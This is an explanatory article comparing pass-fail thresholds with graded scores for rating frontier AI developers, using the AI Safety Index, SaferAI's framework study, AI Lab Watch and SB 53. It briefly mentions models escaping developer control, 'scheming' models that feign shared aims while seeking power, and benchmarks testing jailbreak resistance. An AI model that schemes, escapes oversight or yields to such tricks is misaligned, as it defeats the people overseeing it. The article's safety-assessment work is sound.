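# Pass marks and graded scores for judging AI developers

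## What is the difference between a pass mark and a graded score?

A pass mark is a fixed line that sorts candidates into acceptable and unacceptable. Policy writers also call it a bright-line threshold. A graded score shows how well a candidate meets a standard on a scale with several levels, such as a percentage or a letter grade. Outsiders use or propose both for judging frontier AI developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

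Much of this judging concerns safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies, which use various names for them, including "preparedness framework" and "responsible scaling policy".

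The people who judge developers have different decisions to make. Regulators, as Stelling and colleagues point out, want to know whether a framework meets legal requirements, while investors want to estimate their exposure to AI-related risks. Firms that build a developer's model into their own products may inherit its legal and operational risks, so the trade publication eWeek treated a set of safety grades as a question of vendor governance in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Job seekers matter because a company's reputation affects whom it can hire. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly set of letter grades, aims to inform policymakers and the wider public, which includes voters.

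Some of these decisions have only two outcomes. A draft US Senate bill would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), and an official with that power either blocks a model or lets it through. An investor, by contrast, can hold more or fewer shares, and a job seeker can compare offers. If the evidence is a score, a person making a yes-or-no decision has to choose the number at which to refuse.

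### The driving test and the school report

The British driving test is a familiar example of a pass mark. Under the government's guidance, *Driving test faults and your result*, a learner passes with no more than 15 minor faults (called "driving faults") and no serious or dangerous ones. A learner with no faults and a learner with 15 minor ones get the same pass certificate, but a learner with 16 fails.

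A school report, by contrast, gives a grade for each subject and often an overall average, so a pupil who improves from a D to a B in mathematics can see the change. Parents can't tell from either grade whether the pupil is good enough at mathematics for a particular purpose unless somebody, such as a college admissions office, has set a minimum.

A pass mark and a graded score may rest on much the same measurement. A driving examiner counts faults before deciding whether the learner passes, and tells the learner what the faults were either way. Other road users learn only that the driver passed. An assessor can turn any score into a pass or a fail by choosing a cut-off, but nobody can work out the score from a pass alone.

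### Three separate choices

Choosing between pass-fail and graded results settles only how the assessor reports the judgment. The assessor also has to decide what to compare the developer with and how to combine results from different areas of its work. Arguments about "grading AI companies" often treat these choices as one.

An absolute standard compares a developer with a fixed requirement, while a relative standard compares it with its rivals. The same score can look quite different under each. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. Anthropic's framework ranked first but earned 34% of the available marks. Stelling and colleagues also give a relative benchmark of 54%, which is what a company would score if it adopted every leading practice already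 present among the twelve. Anthropic's score is a little over 60% of that benchmark.

Relative standards also appear inside the frameworks. Several of the twelve companies measure marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists, by comparing their models with competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards weaken across the industry over time. If one company releases a dangerous model, the next can truthfully report that its own equally dangerous model adds little risk, and a third can then point to both.

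California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has a narrower version of the same idea. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the text. The law excludes from "catastrophic risk" any information that a model outputs if the public can already get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer may therefore discount information available in a library, but not information that people can otherwise get only from a rival's chatbot.

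The remaining choice concerns how to combine results. Under an averaging rule, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Under an every-area rule, a developer must reach the required level in each area separately. Suppose an assessor scores a developer in *n* areas, with scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ that add up to 1, and sets the required level at *c*. The averaging rule passes the developer if

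*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ ≥ *c*,

and the every-area rule passes it if

min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) ≥ *c*.

A developer's lowest score can never exceed its weighted average, so any developer that passes the every-area rule also passes the averaging rule with the same pass mark. A developer that passes the averaging rule can still fail the every-area rule. The weights matter only under the averaging rule, where changing them can change whether a developer passes even if its conduct stays the same.

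The driving test combines the two. A learner can make up to 15 minor faults and still pass, so tidy driving elsewhere can make up for clumsy parking, but a single dangerous fault means failing. According to the guidance, repeating the same minor fault may turn it into a serious one, which limits how far a learner can offset weakness in any one skill.

An assessor can combine the three choices freely. For example, suppose two imaginary developers are scored out of 100 on security, testing and governance, with equal weight for each area. Developer A scores 90, 90 and 30. Developer B scores 60 in all three. The required level is 50. Under the graded version of the every-area rule, a developer's result is its lowest score, since that is the highest level it has reached in every area.

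| | Averaging rule | Every-area rule |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute pass mark (50 or more) | A and B both pass | A fails, B passes |
| Relative pass mark (only the better developer passes) | A passes, B fails | A fails, B passes |
| Absolute graded score | A gets 70, B gets 60 | A gets 30, B gets 60 |
| Relative graded score (rank order) | A first, B second | B first, A second |

All eight cells are based on the same evidence. In this example, whether A looks ahead or behind depends on the combining rule, under both pass-fail and graded scoring.

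The Future of Life Institute asks its reviewers to grade companies against absolute performance standards and then averages their assessments, so its index is an absolute graded score with an averaging rule. This is why the best company in the summer 2026 edition could receive only a C+, whereas grading on a curve would have given it an A. A pass mark can also be relative, as when a buyer shortlists the three highest-scoring developers whatever their scores. The top three always pass, however poor the field, and any other developers always fail, however good they are. Under an absolute pass mark, all of the developers could pass, or none.

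### Three uses of the word "threshold"

People who write about AI policy use "threshold" for three different lines, and only one of them is a pass mark for companies.

Legislators use thresholds to decide which companies a law covers. In the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, while smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York amended its law to define "large frontier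 developer" by revenue instead of computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to another law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

A company crosses a coverage threshold when it becomes large enough, or trains a large enough model, for the law's duties to apply. Crossing it doesn't mean the company has done anything wrong. The criteria for a good threshold also have little to do with conduct. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine coverage. The statute directs it to consider whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can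 verify this. Revenue and computing power meet both criteria reasonably well, which is presumably one reason the law uses them.

Developers use "threshold" to mean a level of model ability at which a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. SB 53 also uses the word this way, requiring large developers to describe the thresholds they use to assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. A developer may set several tiers of thresholds.

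Stelling and colleagues describe the logic as "if-then": if a measurable indicator of danger reaches a certain level, a measurable indicator of protection must reach a matching level. For instance, a developer might decide that once a model gives novices substantial help on a test about biological weapons, it cannot be released until its filters stop nearly all requests for such help. If the developer cannot reach the required protection, it should pause development or deployment until it can.

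Such pairs need to be based on a risk tolerance, which is the greatest risk that a developer or regulator will accept, stated as likelihood and severity of harm. A developer that never states its tolerance still implies one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders find an implied tolerance hard to scrutinise. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this point, and their frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

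Crossing a capability threshold shows what a model can do, not whether its developer has behaved well. A developer whose model crosses one complies with its own framework if it applies the promised safeguards, and violates it if it releases the model without them.

The last kind of threshold separates acceptable companies from unacceptable ones by their conduct. A government could set one by granting or refusing licences to develop frontier models. The draft Senate bill's power to block a model comes close, but an official who used it would be judging a product, and might have no objection to the company's other work. The choice between pass marks and graded scores concerns only this last kind of threshold.

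### Relative and absolute responsibility

Concerns about graded scores arose almost as soon as people began to publish them. In April 2024, Stein-Perlman's *Introducing AI Lab Watch* announced a website that listed actions AI companies should take for safety and scored several companies on them. One reader welcomed the site but cautioned people to treat the scores as a measure of relative, not absolute, responsibility. The reader wrote that the top-scoring company could still pose a risk to humanity that reasonable people would find unacceptable, and that no score, however high, meant a company would not cause a catastrophe. The reader took the site to be comparing companies on the assumption that they would keep building ever more powerful AI, which left open whether it was responsible to do so at all.

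AI Lab Watch scored companies against a list of desirable actions rather than on a curve, so in the terms above its standard was absolute. The confusion the reader feared arises later, when people see which company tops a table of scores and conclude that it is doing well enough. A fixed scale does not prevent this, because somebody still has to say which score is good enough, and a list of desirable actions may not specify one.

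A defender of graded scores can reply that many decisions are comparative. Learning that two developers both fall short of a minimum doesn't help an engineer choose between their offers, and a company that has done twice as much as its rivals gets no credit if they all fail. But a ranking doesn't help the engineer decide whether to turn down both offers, or a government decide whether to let any of the companies proceed.

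The reader's caution applies to pass marks as well as grades. An assessor who sets a pass mark too low will certify companies whose risks are unacceptable, and the certificate may reassure the public more than a C+ would. The caution applies most directly when an assessor leaves the minimum unstated or unexplained, either by publishing scores without a pass mark or by announcing a pass mark without saying why it was set at that level.

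Whether a pass mark or a graded score works better depends partly on how developers and the public respond, and three tests help to compare them. The first, resistance to gaming, is how hard it is to improve a result without reducing the risk it is meant to measure. One symptom of gaming is bunching, an unusual cluster of results just on the passing side of a threshold, which suggests that people are aiming for the threshold itself. The second is motivation to improve, which depends on where a developer stands. A company just below a pass mark has a strong reason to do a little more, while one far above or far below it may have none. On a graded scale, each further improvement can bring some reward if people notice it. The third, public information, is how much a person with a few minutes and no technical training can correctly learn from the result, including whether the top-ranked company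 is safe enough.

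## How are AI developers scored today?

Outsiders score AI developers on their written policies, on what they report doing and on how their models behave. The results come as letter grades or percentages. Nearly all are averages, so they depend a good deal on the weights and on how each assessor treats missing evidence.

### Letter grades from a panel

In July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, which covers nine companies. The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, or specific questions, such as whether a company lets outside experts test a model before release. They group the indicators into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities),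 governance and accountability, and information sharing.

Most of the evidence is public. It includes companies' technical documents and policies, interviews with executives, press reports and results on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of model behaviour. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters they seldom disclose, such as protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect anything later.

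Seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance then read the evidence. They don't score the 37 indicators one at a time. Each reviewer gives a company one letter for a whole domain, decides how much each indicator in it should count, and grades only the domains that match his or her expertise. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American university scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages twice:

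domain score = sum of the reviewers' grades in that domain ÷ number of reviewers who graded it

overall score = sum of the six domain scores ÷ 6

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Best domain grade | Worst domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | F |
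| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

The six domains have equal weight, so information sharing, with ten indicators, counts as much as existential safety, with four. Anthropic's best grade was a B+ for information sharing, and its worst was a D+ for existential safety. Those two grades average to a C+, the same as its overall grade.

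The institute appears to round scores down when it converts them to letters. Anthropic received a C+ for a score of 2.66, which is much nearer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3). OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, though the institute's own text gives it a C+ in one place and a C in others. One reviewer could have closed that gap. Even if all seven reviewers had graded a domain, one of them raising OpenAI's grade there by a full letter would have added 1/42, or about 0.024, to its overall score, which is about enough for a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how widely the reviewers disagreed.

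Experts who set the weights themselves can respond to facts a formula would miss, but they may also treat companies unevenly. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. But the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case.

The institute acknowledges that its grading has a more basic limit because companies control most of the evidence. It cannot verify their individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also has trouble telling whether a company does little or just publishes little. Four of the nine companies have not published a safety framework. Of these, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still got a D- in that domain, partly because they have dedicated safety teams, while DeepSeek and Mistral got an F.

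### Percentages for written policies

Other assessors look only at the safety frameworks. An early paper, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), proposed grading each framework from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 indicators to guide the graders. Each grade reflects how well the framework meets the criterion and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. A C, for instance, means that the framework covers the core of the criterion but the company's effort falls just short of what the stakes demand.

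Two of the seven criteria are how likely the framework is to keep risk acceptable if the company follows it, and how likely the company is to follow it. Most people would want to know these things, but they are hard to measure, and Alaga and colleagues acknowledged that different graders might give inconsistent grades. They suggested surveys of experts, workshops after which experts could revise their grades, or audits by people with access to confidential information. The only grades in their paper were samples for imaginary frameworks.

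Stelling and colleagues, whose study of twelve real frameworks came from the nonprofit SaferAI, asked narrower questions that an outsider can check against the text. They broke risk management into 65 criteria and scored every company on each, which made 780 scores. For each score they published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement. A criterion can earn one of seven scores:

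- 0% if the framework doesn't mention it
- 10% for a bare acknowledgement
- 25% for partial treatment with few details
- 50% for a structured approach with important gaps
- 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps
- 90% for excellent and comprehensive treatment
- 100% for the highest possible standard.

A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). When a company can reach the same goal in different ways, some criteria count only the one it does best. For example, a company whose own evaluation is weak can still get full marks for soliciting thorough outside evaluation.

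An older set of SaferAI's scores, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute (2025), shows how the weights work. Anthropic scored 50% for covering the risks already described in the research literature and 10% for justifying why it had left risks out. The two criteria had equal weight, so they averaged 30%. This average made up 40% of the score for risk identification, which made up a quarter of the total. The criterion on left-out risks was worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5% of the total, so a perfect justification would have raised Anthropic's overall score by 4.5 percentage points.

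In the later study, overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, and they note that low scores may be natural in a field this young.

The relative benchmark of 54%, called the "peer ceiling", is a more attainable standard. It combines the highest score that any company achieved on each of the 65 criteria, using the usual weights. Suppose there are two equally weighted criteria, and one company scores 75% and 10% while another scores 10% and 75%. Each averages 42.5%, but the peer ceiling is 75%, which is what either company would score if it matched the other on its weaker criterion.

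| Part of the framework | Median | Best single company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |

The ceiling weakens the common defence that a commitment is impractical, because a rival has already made it. In governance, for example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored 0%. But the ceiling doesn't prove that one company, especially a small one, could afford all the leading practices at once. It also doesn't show what would be enough. A company that copied the industry's best practices in risk analysis would score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because some of the necessary methods don't exist yet.

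All of these percentages measure whether a framework contains certain commitments, not how good those commitments are. A company can earn credit for defining a capability threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that a dangerous model never reaches it. The scores also don't measure whether companies keep their commitments. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A careful company that writes little down may score too low. The study also discloses a possible conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, and G42 came third with 24%.

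SaferAI updated its ranking in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The scores above are for earlier documents. For Anthropic, that is version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### One researcher's scorecard

AI Lab Watch, a website Zach Stein-Perlman launched in 2024, covered more of what companies do but relied on one person's judgment. He rewrote the scorecard in 2025, grouping its recommended actions on extreme risks into seven categories. He weighted each category by its importance for safety and by how much the available evidence revealed. In the July 2025 version, Anthropic scored highest with 27%, followed by Google DeepMind with 21%, OpenAI with 17%, Meta with 5%, xAI and Microsoft with 3% each, and DeepSeek with 1% (AI Lab Watch, 2025).

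| Category | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points towards Anthropic's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 11.9 |
| Preventing models from scheming | 21% | 3% | 0.6 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 9.5 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 1.4 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0.4 |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 2.8 |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0.8 |

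No company scored above 8% for preventing "scheming", which here means that a model pretends to share its developer's aims while working to gain power. Anthropic earned more than three quarters of its points from risk assessment and safety research, so readers who care mostly about security would learn very little from its overall score of 27%.

Stein-Perlman had doubts about the numbers too. The website described its scores and weights as largely judgment calls, and he endorsed "the words more than the numbers". When he announced the new version in Stein-Perlman (2025), *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader asked why it showed so many numbers if he didn't feel great about them. He replied that they were much better than nothing and gave real information that a more cautious design would lose. One of the site's designers added that they helped readers find the interesting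 parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

Another reader wanted the percentages removed. He called it silly to give a score based on guesswork, and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. On AI Lab Watch, 100% would presumably mean that a company had done everything on the list to the site author's satisfaction, though the list was not exhaustive. Scores in the middle of the scale are even harder to interpret, because many different combinations of strengths and weaknesses can produce the same number.

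Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the website in September 2025, leaving open the possibility that he or someone else would take it up again.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

A percentage is easier to interpret when it comes from counting something. In 2023 the White House persuaded fifteen companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, covering matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for an indicator if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, a score of 83%.

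Each indicator is in effect a small pass mark, and the total is a graded score with an averaging rule. The arithmetic is transparent, but a commitment counts for more if it has more indicators. Public reporting has seven indicators and makes up 23% of the total. Securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to copy it) has only three and makes up 10%. Easy points also count as much as hard ones. All sixteen companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues note the market already encourages. None got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

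The average company scored 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety that publishes technical reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. These six may behave better than the others, or they may just be better at documenting what they do, and the scores don't show which.

Scoring yes-or-no questions still required judgment. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. The full team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises, such as "protecting children". Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection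 organisations, even though its encryption of users' messages hides child sexual abuse from investigators.

They also gave companies credit for promises that didn't apply to them. Fourteen of the sixteen scored 100% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them made no models that produce either.

### Testing the models themselves

Scores based on company documents are weak evidence of how a model responds when somebody asks it for help with a crime. Some newer scores measure this directly. In *Toward a safer future* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched an index on 1 December 2026 that scores models on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones on the same subjects. The harmless requests are necessary because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. The firm combines the two rates, giving more weight to refusals, and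 one of its five tests checks whether models still refuse when someone uses common tricks to get around their refusals. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ranked four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break their safeguards reliably.

A company can't improve its result on such a test by writing a better policy. But the test only assesses a model, and a developer whose model reliably refuses harmful requests may still have poor security or no plan for more dangerous systems. The range of harms is also narrow. Artificial Analysis began with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and help with biological or chemical weapons, and left out areas where the right answer is a matter of judgment, such as bias and manipulation. Microsoft and NVIDIA, which develop their own models, are among the industry partners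 that helped identify the harms of most concern.

The Future of Life Institute combines all three kinds of evidence. Its "current harms" domain uses benchmark results alongside reported incidents such as lawsuits over users' suicides, while other domains cover policies and company structure. This captures more about a company but makes the total harder to interpret. A rise of 0.2 could come from a better-behaved model, a new whistleblowing policy or a change in the reviewers' priorities.

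### How assessors treat missing evidence

Security of model weights is a good test of these methods because companies have a legitimate reason to withhold details that could help attackers. The Future of Life Institute leaves spending on this security out of its index because companies rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues gave a company zero if they found no public evidence, and eleven of the sixteen companies got zero for the whole commitment. They argue that at least one company had published evidence for every indicator, so the others could probably say more without helping attackers. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for the security measures that a company's framework describes, whether or not the company has put them in place.

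A company with excellent security that it kept secret would therefore lose nothing on the index and get no points on the White House commitments, while SaferAI would mark it on how well it described its plans. None of the three results would show how hard its models are to steal. An auditor with confidential access, as Alaga and colleagues proposed, could assess this.

### Do the rankings agree?

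The table below covers the four companies that appear in all four company scores described above, plus xAI and Microsoft, which appear in three. Its columns are the AI Safety Index, SaferAI's study of frameworks, AI Lab Watch and the White House study.

| Company | Index, June 2026 (out of 4.3) | Frameworks, 2025 | Safety actions, July 2025 | White House commitments, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
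| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 27% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 17% | 83% |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the last column) | 2.01 | 20% | 21% | 77% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 5% | 67% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 3% | – |
| Microsoft | – | 18% | 3% | 73% |

The rankings are quite similar. For the four companies that everyone scored, each of the other three rankings matches the index's except that two adjacent companies are swapped. Anthropic ranks first in three of the four rankings and second in the other.

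The levels, by contrast, differ widely. Microsoft's scores of 73% and 3% come from evidence only about seven months apart. The higher score means it had published evidence of keeping 22 of 30 fairly modest promises. The lower one means Stein-Perlman thought it had done almost none of what he wanted companies to do about extreme risks.

Differences in scope also explain some of the swaps. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind. They explain that they count only explicit commitments, while other assessors give credit for research and technical reports. Meta's framework was more specific about how its models could cause harm and about monitoring them after release, whereas Google DeepMind's used more discretionary wording. Scope may not fully explain the difference, though. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain, yet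 its reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Both companies had updated their frameworks by then, so the new texts or the different judges could explain the reversal.

The agreement is also weaker evidence because the assessors share indicators. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers do their own grading, but they work partly from SaferAI's underlying evidence on frameworks and AI Lab Watch's records of published safety research. All of the assessors also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so if a company's public account of itself is misleading, several of these scores could be wrong in the same direction.

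## What happens when the same grades are turned into a pass mark?

The Future of Life Institute sets no minimum acceptable grade for its AI Safety Index, but readers can apply several different pass marks to the domain grades in the summer 2026 edition.

### From letters to points

The institute's scale gives 4.3 points for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, 3.3 for a B+, 3.0 for a B, 2.7 for a B-, 2.3 for a C+, 2.0 for a C, 1.7 for a C-, 1.3 for a D+, 1.0 for a D, 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. Converting the letters gives these figures:

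| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Average of letters | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.55 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.95 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.05 | 1.32 |
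| Z.ai | 0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

OpenAI's average, for example, is (2.3 + 2.0 + 2.3 + 1.3 + 2.0 + 2.7) ÷ 6 = 12.6 ÷ 6 = 2.10.

Every average in the table is lower than the published score, presumably because the institute averages the exact domain scores and rounds them down too when it prints the letters. A printed C could therefore mean anything from 2.0 to just under 2.3, and an F anything below 0.7. Google DeepMind would fail a pass mark of 2.0 on its letters but passes on its published score. The published scores are the better guide to an overall pass mark. The letters are good enough for a minimum in each domain, because a D+ still means at least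 1.3 even if the institute has rounded it down.

### Seven rules, five verdicts

| Rule | Companies that pass |
|---|---|
| Overall score of at least 1.3 (D+) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Overall score of at least 2.0 (C) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Overall score of at least 2.3 (C+) | Anthropic |
| At least a D in every domain | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
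| At least a D+ in every domain | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| At least a C in five of the six domains | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| At least a C in every domain | None |

"Companies must earn a C" could describe three of these rules. Three companies pass under one, two under another, and none under the third. If companies need a C in every domain, all nine fail on existential safety, where the best grade is a D+. If they need only a D+ in every domain, Google DeepMind still fails because of its D for existential safety, although its other five grades are all C- or better.

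The evidence would have to change a great deal to affect the results as much as the rule does. Anthropic's score would have to fall by more than 0.66 for no company to pass the overall mark of 2.0. DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55, the largest change for any company since the previous edition in winter 2025.

Anthropic's grades show why averaging produces more passes at the C level. Its existential safety grade is 0.7 points below a C, but its B+ for information sharing is 1.3 points above a C, which more than makes up for the shortfall. Even a zero for existential safety would lower its overall score by less than 0.3, so Anthropic would still pass comfortably.

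Some of this offsetting is reasonable, because outsiders can find and criticise weaknesses more easily in an open company. But companies also earn credit in the information-sharing domain for steps such as answering the institute's survey and publishing a chatbot's standing instructions. Neither would help a company control a system more capable than its own staff. The reviewers said that even the three strongest companies had "no explicit safety strategy" for such systems, and that they outscored the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

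That finding also counts against the D+ version of the every-area rule, which would certify Anthropic and OpenAI as acceptable in a domain where reviewers thought neither had a credible plan.

### Pass marks inside the letters

A letter scale has a pass mark at each boundary between letters. OpenAI narrowly missed a C+, and xAI's score of 0.65 is 0.05 short of a D-. The institute uses the lowest boundary as a pass mark when it announces that three companies received failing grades, and the news outlet Axios repeated that announcement in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

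The number of failures depends on the rounding. If the institute had rounded to the nearest letter, six of the nine companies would have received a higher grade: Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. Only Mistral would have failed, because 0.33 is slightly nearer to 0 than to 0.7. The institute also pointed out that the United States, China and Europe each had one failing company, but with ordinary rounding only Europe would have had one.

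Boundaries can also exaggerate or hide changes over time. The figures below come from the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 scorecard and the two editions since.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |

OpenAI's reported fall from C+ to C came from a drop of 0.03 points. Its letter grade is now the same as a year earlier, although the company has kept 0.18 of the 0.21 points it gained in between. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much as OpenAI's, but its letter grade stayed the same. Readers who see only the letters, as in the Axios report, would think that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tied, when the gap between them is nine times OpenAI's drop.

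A fall of 0.03 could easily come from the reviewers, since one reviewer's grade in one domain can move an overall score by about that much. Two of the eight reviewers who graded the winter edition for the Future of Life Institute had left by the summer, and one new reviewer had joined. The institute also changed the test by adding indicators on safety incidents and military use to the current harms domain.

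Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score fell by 17 points to 41, but Stanford's researchers had added indicators, made several existing ones more demanding and scored some companies for the first time. If a buyer had required 50 points, the average developer would have gone from passing to failing, and the buyer could not have told from the totals how much of the fall came from the developers' conduct.

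OpenAI's average fell slightly between the winter and summer editions, but its lowest grade rose, so it improved under the graded version of the every-area rule. Its grades rose from D to D+ for existential safety and from C- to C for current harms. They fell from B to C+ for risk assessment, from C+ to C for governance and from B to B- for information sharing. The number of companies with at least a D+ in every domain rose from zero to two over the same period.

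### What measurement error does to a pass mark

A company's true score is the average it would get if a very large number of similar experts read the same evidence. The average from a panel of seven will usually be a little above or below it, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference. The individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so nobody outside the institute can calculate the standard error, and the figure of 0.15 used here is an assumption.

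A standard error of about 0.14 points is plausible for the overall score. If four reviewers graded each domain independently, and their grades in a domain had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the distance from a B to a C+, the standard error would be 0.7 ÷ √24, or about 0.14. It would be larger if a strict reviewer tended to be strict in every domain. The standard error also excludes any mistake that all the reviewers share, such as believing a misleading company document.

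If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance of passing is

Φ((true score − pass mark) ÷ standard error),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For a true score of 1.8 and a pass mark of 2.0, this is Φ(−0.2 ÷ 0.15) = Φ(−1.33), or about 9%.

| True score | Chance of passing at 2.0 |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.4% |
| 1.8 | 9% |
| 1.9 | 25% |
| 2.0 | 50% |
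| 2.1 | 75% |
| 2.2 | 91% |
| 2.4 | 99.6% |

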